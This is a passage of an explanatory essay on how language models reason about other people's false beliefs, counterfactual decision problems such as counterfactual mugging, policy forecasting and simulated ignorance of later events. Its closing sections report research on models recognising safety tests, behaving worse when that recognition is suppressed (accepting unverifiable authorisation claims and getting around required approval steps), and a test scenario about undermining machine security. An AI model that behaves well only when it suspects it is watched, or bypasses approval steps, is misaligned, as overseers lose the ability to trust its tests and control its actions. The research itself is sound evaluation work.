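GPT-5 almost always said that the person was unaware, yet got more than a third of the predictions wrong. One of GPT-4o's chains of thought shows how this can happen. In the story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o had to predict whether the neighbour would offer to help or call animal control. It reasoned about what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" there was a snake and chose animal control, although nothing in the story gives the neighbour any reason to suspect one.

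The first column probably overstates what the models understand. Every main character in SimpleToM is unaware of the hidden fact, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, got 91.8% on this question but only 22.1% on the behaviour question. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) identified the same weakness in a test about tactless remarks, where the speaker never knew the relevant fact, and added stories in which the speaker probably did know.

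The judgment question is also ambiguous. "Was that reasonable?" can mean "Did Mary act sensibly, given what she knew?" or "Was buying those chips a good idea?" Scores as low as 10% suggest that some models consistently answered the second question. The behaviour question is clearer, so its results are better evidence that a model's knowledge of the truth affects its predictions about people who don't know it.

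The reminder closed much of the gap on behaviour, so the models could often use the belief once the prompt drew attention to it. Asking them to think step by step was less effective. It raised GPT-4o's score from 49.5% to 62.8% but slightly lowered Llama 3.1 405B's.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tried several remedies on smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B recognised what people knew in 99.4% of the SimpleToM stories but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. A reminder raised prediction accuracy to 63.2%, and briefly training the model on a related question with its answer raised it to 69.7%. Putting such a question and answer in the prompt instead raised it to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy in judging people's behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%.

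These figures also depend on how answers are scored. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities that the models gave to each option. When Gu, Tafjord and colleagues had models generate their answers instead, the same Llama model scored 88.1% on knowledge and 38.5% on behaviour. Both methods show a gap between knowledge and behaviour, but its size differs.

### Characters who know too much

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, asked models to speak as characters in 480 scenes that contained a fact the character couldn't know. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact. For example, a key might be in a blue jar in one version and a green jar in the other. A character who can't know where the key is should mention both jars about equally often, so mentions of the jar from the other version show how often a model would mention the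 correct one by guessing.

Eleven open-weight models had characters use the content of speech they could not hear 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. The gap was 67 points for speech in a language the characters could not understand. When asked, most of the models correctly stated what the character could perceive. What the characters should not have known affected where they searched for things as well as what they said.

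Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked, but this depended partly on the format. Changing the scene's layout and the character's description together raised two of these models' leak rates from near zero to 13 and 21 points. Extra thinking rarely helped. Having the model write the line as the scene's author instead of playing the character barely reduced leaks, so they don't come from confusion about who is speaking.

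Giving the model only what the character could observe stopped the leaks. This worked because the hidden fact was in the prompt, where a developer could remove it. It wouldn't work for a character who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, because the fact that the capital is Canberra is in the model's weights.

That difference limits what we can learn about these failures from the earlier evidence on false premises. In SimpleToM and Zhang's scenes, the same text gives the model both the truth and the clues to what the character knows, so the model doesn't have to set aside a stored fact about Mary's chips. These failures are only analogous to a model reverting to base 10, in that the model grasps a condition in both cases and then fails to apply it. Of the failures described here, researchers have traced only the failure to confirm users' false beliefs to the model checking a claim against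 its own knowledge.

A more direct test would combine the two situations by asking a model to predict the total a shopkeeper writes down after mistakenly adding prices in base 9, or the result a programmer expects after misreading a minus sign. A model that can't add in base 9 when told to would presumably do no better at predicting the shopkeeper's total. Skill at base-9 addition would be weaker evidence of success, since the model could still predict the correct base-10 total.

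### When the familiar story gives the wrong answer

The story about John and the cat has many near-copies in print, so a model can answer questions about it from memory. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tests like this one about as well as nine-year-old children. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to the tests that reversed the right answers, and GPT-3.5 failed.

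In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. When Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself, GPT-3.5 gave 87%. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a chest to a box while John is out of the room. When Ullman made both containers transparent, GPT-3.5 gave a 94% probability that John, back in the room, thought the cat was still in the chest.

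In these errors, GPT-3.5 attributed a false belief to people who could see the truth or had no reason to be mistaken. This is the opposite of a leak, because the model would have answered correctly if its knowledge of where the cat was had leaked into the prediction. It seems to have followed the stock plot, in which the returning character is always mistaken.

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story a little at a time and found a more specific cause. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is inside. A model could lack this common sense about seeing and still have no difficulty keeping beliefs apart from facts.

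Reasoning models can handle most, but not all, of Ullman's changes. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories on the same principles so that the models couldn't have been trained on them. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a version of Claude. Claude got full marks on five of the seven kinds of change with reasoning switched on, but lost marks on four of those five when reasoning was off.

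All the models did badly on the other two kinds, in which the moved object is in plain view. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would go to the chest. GPT-5 got half the marks when the containers were transparent and none when the object was on top of a container.

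The researchers suggest that these stories are easy only for someone who can picture the room. Claude's recognition of the task as a "classic" also suggests that it may have followed the stock plot. A reader could still defend Claude's answer, because Adu might walk towards the chest before noticing the flower. With so few stories, the result is better evidence that reasoning models still make this type of error than of how often they make it.

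Wording can also influence which belief a model attributes to a character. Trott, Taylor and Jones (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models and found that they were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the". People showed a bias of similar size, but they were more sensitive than the models to what John actually knew, and that greater sensitivity is harder to explain by the words alone.

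### Beliefs, photographs and copied lists

A model might handle John's mistaken belief with a mechanism specific to minds, or with one that it uses for any outdated record. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared false beliefs with photographs that no longer match the scene and with lists in Python. If a program sets `b = a.copy()` and then changes `a`, the list `b` keeps its old values, much as John keeps his old belief. If it sets `b = a` instead, `b` changes too, like the belief of someone who stayed to watch.

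The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a matching prompt, mostly in Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers. Heads around layers 29 to 35 mattered when the prompts differed in whether the belief still matched the world, while heads around layers 36 to 46 mattered when they differed in the answer. When the prompts differed in both ways, the sum of the two sets of effects predicted the combined effects with a correlation of 0.98. The model seems to determine whether the belief is out of date and then retrieve the old or new location accordingly.

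Much the same heads did the first job in all three settings. Their effects in the belief stories correlated at 0.76 with those for photographs and 0.87 with those for code. The researchers also averaged the difference in these heads' outputs between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added it while the model read belief stories. This pushed the model towards the alternative answer about as strongly as the difference taken from the belief stories did.

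They then removed the signal for a false belief just before the final layers. The later heads had been attending mainly to the object's old location, but now attended more to its current one. The signal therefore works like a pointer, directing those heads' attention.

This is good evidence that the model keeps both the belief and the fact available, as the two equations require. It doesn't show that the same heads handle suppositions. The stories state both the old and the new location, and the model has to pick one, whereas supposing that Paris is in Italy requires it to override a fact in its weights. The experiments also used only three story templates, and Sahin and colleagues don't settle whether the model has other mechanisms specific to beliefs.

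One might expect training on text by many authors to produce a general mechanism of this sort. A medieval physician's letter recommends bleeding, and a deceived husband in a novel goes on trusting his wife. To predict the next sentence of either, a model has to use the writer's or character's belief rather than the truth. On this view, a model has had more practice at representing beliefs it doesn't share than at almost any other kind of false premise, so failures with base 9 would be weak evidence of how well it predicts people.

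The small effect of Mary's false beliefs in KaBLE and the results of *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) both support this view. That paper tested whether models could plan actions that would give someone a particular belief. In its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 25 percentage points more often than people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as people, and Claude Opus 4.1 did 18 points worse.

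Zhang's results are the main difficulty for this explanation. The open-weight models had also learned from novels and letters, yet their characters used facts the characters couldn't know, even when the models wrote as the author. Training on text by many authors may enable a model to keep different people's beliefs apart without ensuring that it does so. Novels also seldom test this ability, because a careful novelist gives a character few chances to reveal what the character doesn't know.

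### People and models with other habits of reasoning

Someone can know all the relevant facts and still reason differently from the predictor. In a problem that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people chose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble pays 3,200 on average (0.8 × 4,000), but 80% of people took the certain money. A predictor who expected everyone to choose the higher average would be wrong about most of them.

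In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues had models including GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus predict choices between gambles from a large collection of human decisions. The predictions were closer to the choices with the highest expected value, or average payoff, than to the choices people made. When the models instead inferred someone's preferences from a choice, their inferences closely matched those of human volunteers, because people also tend to assume that others are rational.

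The agreement with the volunteers suggests that models learn how people explain behaviour, and people explain it as more rational than it is. The alternative is that this is another leak, in which the model's own way of choosing replaces the person's. Under either explanation, no stored fact contradicts the prompt, so the link to false premises is again an analogy.

Training on people's actual choices can correct much of the error. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The model predicted the choices of new participants better than established psychological models did.

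Models can also predict the results of whole experiments. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. In a 2024 working paper from the same research, GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments in the United States correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. This is compatible with Liu's finding, because a model can predict which of two messages will persuade more people without getting any one person's reasoning right.

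People tend to overestimate how much others know of what they know themselves, a bias psychologists call "the curse of knowledge". In a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, the workshop proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot asks whether models without this bias have a perfect theory of mind or lack something human. A model can predict people without sharing the bias, but it has to account for it. Otherwise, even a model that perfectly tracks what a pupil knows will mispredict a teacher who overestimates the pupil's knowledge.

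When a model predicts its own behaviour, it doesn't have to track a separate set of beliefs, because the agent's beliefs are its own. Felix Binder and colleagues tested self-prediction in *Looking Inward* (2024) by training GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether they would favour a short-term or long-term option. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even though the second model had been trained on examples of the first model's behaviour. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

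Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage for knowledge of language in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). A model's judgments about which sentences were grammatical matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The mistakes in both studies can't come from confusing someone else's belief with the truth. A model that describes its own behavior wrongly may have no reliable way to work out what it would do without doing it. For a short task, a developer can run the model and see what it does.

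## Judging policies by cases that are not actual

A prediction about a tourist or a chatbot usually concerns one situation. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent or institution does in each situation it might face, so judging it means considering all of them. The usual way to do this is to ask how good the outcome would be in each situation and give more weight to the likelier ones:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s,\pi).$$

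Here $\pi$ is the policy, $P(s)$ is the probability of situation $s$, and $U(s,\pi)$ is how good the outcome is if $s$ arises while the policy is in force.

Suppose a town can build a flood wall for $2 million, and there is a one in ten chance of a flood that would do $50 million of damage without it. The expected damage without the wall is $5 million, so building it is the right decision even if no flood comes. Anyone who reviews that decision later has to count the damage a flood would have done, even though they know there wasn't one.

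### Paying after losing a coin toss

The town decides before it knows whether a flood will come. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov describes a choice made after the outcome is known. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and you must decide whether to hand over the $100.

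In advance, the two policies have these values:

$$V(\text{pay}) = \tfrac12 \times 10{,}000 - \tfrac12 \times 100 = 4{,}950, \qquad V(\text{refuse}) = 0.$$

The outcome on heads depends on what the policy prescribes for tails, so $U$ depends on the whole policy. But once you know that the coin landed tails, the probability of tails is 1. The same formula then gives −100 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the dispute is about which probabilities to use.

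Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay Omega. You first hear of the game after the coin toss, so you could not have signed a contract beforehand to lose $1,000 whenever you refused. Such a contract would have made paying the cheaper option. You will also never meet Omega again.

Theories of rational choice disagree about whether to pay, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* explains. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an act causes, recommends refusing because paying can't change how the coin landed. Evidential decision theory also considers what an act is evidence of, but it too recommends refusing, because once you know the coin landed tails, paying isn't evidence of any gain. Updateless decision theory recommends paying because it chooses the policy that looks best across both results of the toss.

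Whichever theory is right, comparing the policies requires working out what would have happened on heads. The reasoner has to suppose that the coin landed heads, despite knowing that it didn't, keep the facts about Omega's predictions and promises, and conclude that Omega would have paid. A reasoner who can't do this, and counts the heads case as zero because it didn't happen, will value the policy of paying at −$50. That reasoner might still be right to refuse, but couldn't say what a policy of refusing gives up.

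Someone can also accept the calculation and still refuse to pay. Before the toss, it would be worth taking a pill that made you pay on tails. But once the coin has landed tails, the $10,000 is out of reach, and a person who cares only about outcomes that can still happen gains nothing by paying. On this view, it is good to be the kind of person who pays, but that isn't a reason to pay now.

Another objection is that the figure of $4,950 leaves out other predictors. A rival might give $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. The policy of paying gains $4,950 on average from Omega but misses out on $10,000 from the rival, so it is better than refusing only if meeting Omega is more than about twice as likely as meeting the rival. People who judge policies by their value in advance have to count the rival even if they meet Omega instead.

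### Understanding a decision theory and preferring it

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues collected problems of this general type in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024). In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted you would take only that box. It left the box empty if it predicted you would also take a second box, which contains $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because that choice is evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already inside.

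The current version of the dataset, DTBench, separates competence from preference. It has 407 capability questions with correct answers, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case, and 130 attitude questions without correct answers. In one attitude question, quoted in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), two exact copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the model has to choose between cooperating and defecting. Each player in this game does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

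Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the score from random guessing at 40%. A model that favours one theory and correctly works out what another recommends is reasoning from a principle it doesn't accept. The score is therefore good evidence that the best models can do this when the question supplies the situation and the payoffs.

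The attitude questions are harder to interpret. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more competent models tended to agree more with evidential decision theory. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among Anthropic's models. Letting these models reason for longer raised both their competence and their agreement with the theory.

However, Mythos 5 may instead have been following functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is used, including in a predictor's model of the agent. In 102 answers, Mythos 5 worked out what this theory or a related one would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that the functional and evidential theories agreed, and it always followed them. In the other 12, it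 concluded that they disagreed, and it followed the functional theory 10 times. A model's agreement with evidential decision theory is therefore weak evidence of whether it would pay Omega, because the evidential and updateless theories disagree in that case.

One of the 12 cases, known as XOR blackmail, shows that judging by policy doesn't always favour paying. A company may be facing a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor knows whether the scandal is coming and sends a letter demanding $100 million only if exactly one of two things is true: the scandal is coming, or the company would pay on receiving the letter. The letter arrives. Paying would be a sign that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory recommends it. If the probability of a scandal is $p$, the expected losses in millions of dollars are

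$$\text{pay: } 150p + 100(1-p), \qquad \text{refuse: } 150p.$$

A company that would pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, and loses $100 million each time, while a company that would refuse gets it only when the scandal is coming anyway. With a 1% chance of scandal, a company loses $100.5 million on average if its policy is to pay and $1.5 million if its policy is to refuse.

Mythos 5 compared the two policies and chose to refuse. But it recognised the problem, named the paper it came from, and wrote "The expected answer: No." The reasoning was correct, but the model might have reached the same answer from memory or by guessing what the examiner wanted. Anthropic also notes that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choices.

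### Forecasting the effect of a public measure

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes judging a decision theory like a public policy, by how people would fare if education or some other intervention made a whole population follow it. More ordinary policies, such as paying people to get vaccinated, are hard to judge because someone who was paid might have got vaccinated anyway, just as a patient who took a drug and recovered might have recovered without it. A randomised trial deals with this by comparing groups that differ only by chance and in whether the policy applied to them.

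Trials are slow and expensive, so researchers would like language models to predict the results. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, applied an automated method to 276 field experiments from well-known economics research and predicted 78% of the outcomes correctly. Accuracy was lower for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The 78% figure is an average over many studies, as is the high correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the results of American survey experiments. Neither measures how far off the forecast for a single measure might be, which a town considering that measure needs to know.

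*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. A model read a description of each participant and what they were offered, then gave a probability that they got vaccinated. The predicted effect of an offer is the difference between the predicted vaccination rates with and without it. The researchers used GPT-4o and four open-weight models, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 in two sizes each, and compared their predictions with the results for participants they had set aside. The table gives the effect of offering Swedes 200 kronor.

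| Source of the estimate | Effect on vaccination (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Participants set aside for the test | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o without extra training | 4.2 |
| Four open models trained on related trials and surveys | 45, 20, 8 and −5 |
| Four open models trained on a fifth of the trial | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| That fifth of the trial on its own | 1.6 |

Without data from the trial, the open models were unreliable. Before any extra training, their estimates of some vaccination rates were off by as much as 75 percentage points in Sweden and 57 in Ghana. Training on related studies removed the largest errors in the rates, but the predicted effects still varied widely.

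Training on part of the trial made the predictions look much better, with over 80% of the predicted vaccination rates as close to the real ones as chance variation allows. But the models had mostly reproduced the results of the people they were trained on, including chance differences between groups. In Sweden, when the models trained only on a fifth of the trial, their typical error for the effects was 2.3 to 3.0 points, which is no better than the 2.3-point error from predicting that none of the five Swedish offers would have any effect.

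A model can therefore reproduce how many people get vaccinated without having learned how an offer changes that number. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point in its title. However, the trials were too small to show that the models trained on them had learned nothing about the effects, since chance alone could produce a typical error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. All five models are also much weaker than the best models of December 2026.

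Giving a model better information about the policy may help. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, built a specialised model to predict which of China's flexible workers would join a pension scheme. Most of its improvement came from removing errors from its training examples and adding cues to the prompt, including local pension rules and statistical estimates of how various factors affect enrolment. Those estimates are based on past behaviour, so they can be unreliable when a new policy differs from anything people have faced. The researchers wanted to avoid this weakness, but a model that relies on the estimates may share it.

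### Pretending not to know what happened

GPT-4o's forecast for the Swedish payment, 4.2 points, matches the effect that the original researchers published before OpenAI trained the model, so GPT-4o may have memorized it. Qwen3 32B came within about two points of the effects in Ghana without being given any data from the trial, but those results were also public before its training. Models don't always reproduce results that were in their training data, though. OLMo 2's public training data includes a report of the Swedish trial, and OLMo 2 still got the effects wrong.

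Testing forecasts on future events avoids this problem, but the outcomes may not be known for years. Researchers have therefore tried telling models to reason from an earlier date, for example to forecast the 2024 American election using only what people knew before 2023. The false premise "it is January 2023" is unusual because it requires the model to set aside everything it learned about the following years without listing any of it, whereas "Paris is in Italy" only replaces one fact with another.

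Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether nine models could do this. They used 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The answers to 201 of the questions became known before any of the models' training data ended, and the answers to the other 276 became known after all of it had ended. The researchers scored each forecast by

$$B = (p - y)^2,$$

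where $p$ is the probability the model gave to "yes" and $y$ is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

Without special instructions, the models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only information from before January 2023 should have removed this advantage if they could set their later knowledge aside, but it removed only 48% of it. The instruction worked best on business questions, where it removed 91% of the advantage, and worst on politics and international affairs, at 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn heavily reported events, such as elections, too thoroughly to ignore them.

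Some of the remaining advantage could be due to timing, since the older questions were settled within about sixteen months of the pretended date and the newer ones more than two years after it. Even a forecaster who knew nothing of events after January 2023 would probably find the newer questions harder.

A comparison between two models gives better evidence that knowledge leaked into the forecasts. GPT-5.1's training data ended before the last three months of 2024, while DeepSeek-V3.2's ended after most or all of that period. On the same questions about those months, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions that neither model could have known the answers to, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse, so better forecasting skill doesn't explain its lead. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one quarter, but the difference can't be due to difficulty, because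 both models answered the same questions.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning made little difference once they had been told the date. The three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, kept a larger advantage on the older questions than the other six did, 0.097 against 0.067 when all nine wrote out their reasoning. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning models' written reasoning mentioned nothing after the pretended date. A model can avoid mentioning what happened and still give a probability that reflects it, so a researcher can't detect the leak by reading the written reasoning.

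A model that correctly forecasts the effects of a past policy may be recalling them from its training data, so its success is weak evidence that it can judge a new policy. Li and colleagues recommend testing forecasts only on events that the model's training data doesn't cover. The newest models have the fewest such events to be tested on, because their training data usually runs closest to the present.

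### What a model says it would do

Developers also want to know a model's own policy, especially for situations too rare or dangerous to wait for. The easiest method is to ask the model, "What would you do if...?" Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios.

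In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how well such answers predict behaviour. They used nine evaluations of behaviours including cheating, lying under pressure, and breaking rules while using tools. In one, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each school or university subject. They then asked the model to predict those rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 would mean that the predictions perfectly matched the pattern of which situations made the behaviour more or less common, and 0 that they gave no indication of it.

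| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
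| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about AI agents in general, and no better than other models' answers about themselves. When a model says what it would do, it seems to be describing how it expects AI assistants to behave. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for an AI agent in general.

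The average correlation of 0.04 is low partly because some models predicted that they would never show the behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give up a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject, and predictions that never vary were counted as a correlation of zero. When the researchers instead asked which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour, the average correlation rose to 0.22, so the models were apparently better at comparing situations than at estimating a rate.

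The newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions about that kind of behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried placing models in invented situations like the one of interest, instead of asking them. The correlation was only 0.14 on average, although it reached 0.56 on a test of serious misbehaviour by AI agents. Small differences between the invented situation and the real one may matter a great deal, just as irrelevant changes in a prompt can affect whether a model uses a stated fact or a stored one.

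### When a model suspects a test

One difference between invented and real situations is that a model may recognise the invented ones. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 found a prescription for the blood thinner warfarin at ten times the normal dose. A machine was due to dispense it automatically, and no pharmacist was on duty. In its reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the "correct" behaviour would be, and decided to alert someone without intervening itself. It might have done the same for a real patient, but the test can't show whether it would.

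Anthropic used three methods to measure the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Researchers asked it afterwards how likely it was that the situation was a test, compared its internal states with states associated with being tested, and used a second network to translate its internal states into short descriptions. All three methods showed a good deal of suspicion during tests, but they often gave different results for which conversations raised it. Scenarios based on employees' real coding sessions raised the least suspicion. The model still rated these as more likely to be tests than real sessions, and the translated descriptions showed the same difference.

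To find out whether suspicion of being tested changes behaviour, the researchers tried to suppress it in Mythos 5. They compared the model's internal states on descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when watched with its states on descriptions of one that doesn't. They then subtracted a small amount of the difference from the model's states during 200 test scenarios, chosen partly because the model often voiced suspicion in them. The model mentioned being tested significantly less often and misbehaved more, particularly by accepting claims of authorisation that it couldn't check and getting around steps that required approval. In many of these cases, it still identified the problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway.

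This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depends on it detecting signs of a test, but the evidence is limited. Two other directions related to testing had smaller and less consistent effects. The researchers also subtracted differences unrelated to tests, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, and some of these subtractions changed the misbehaviour score by a comparable amount. Part of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the network in any way. Anthropic describes the overall increases as modest and says that earlier models behaved in real use much as it had expected from its tests.

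When a model suspects that it is being tested, it responds to a different situation $s$, in the formula for a policy's value, from the one the developer has in mind. Telling the model to suppose that the scenario is real adds another premise, which it might accept in words but not act on. Developers could instead make the scenario more convincing or try to train the model to believe that it is real, though such training brings its own difficulties.

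There may be a limit to how convincing some scenarios can be. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model finds a note from an earlier copy of itself explaining how to undermine the security of the machine it is running on. A real note like this would probably seem suspicious too, and if it did, the model's behaviour in the test would be a fair guide to its behaviour in a real case. If real emergencies look ordinary to the model, the test could be misleading. Anthropic can't yet tell which is true, because it lacks a reliable supply of real conversations with equally high stakes.
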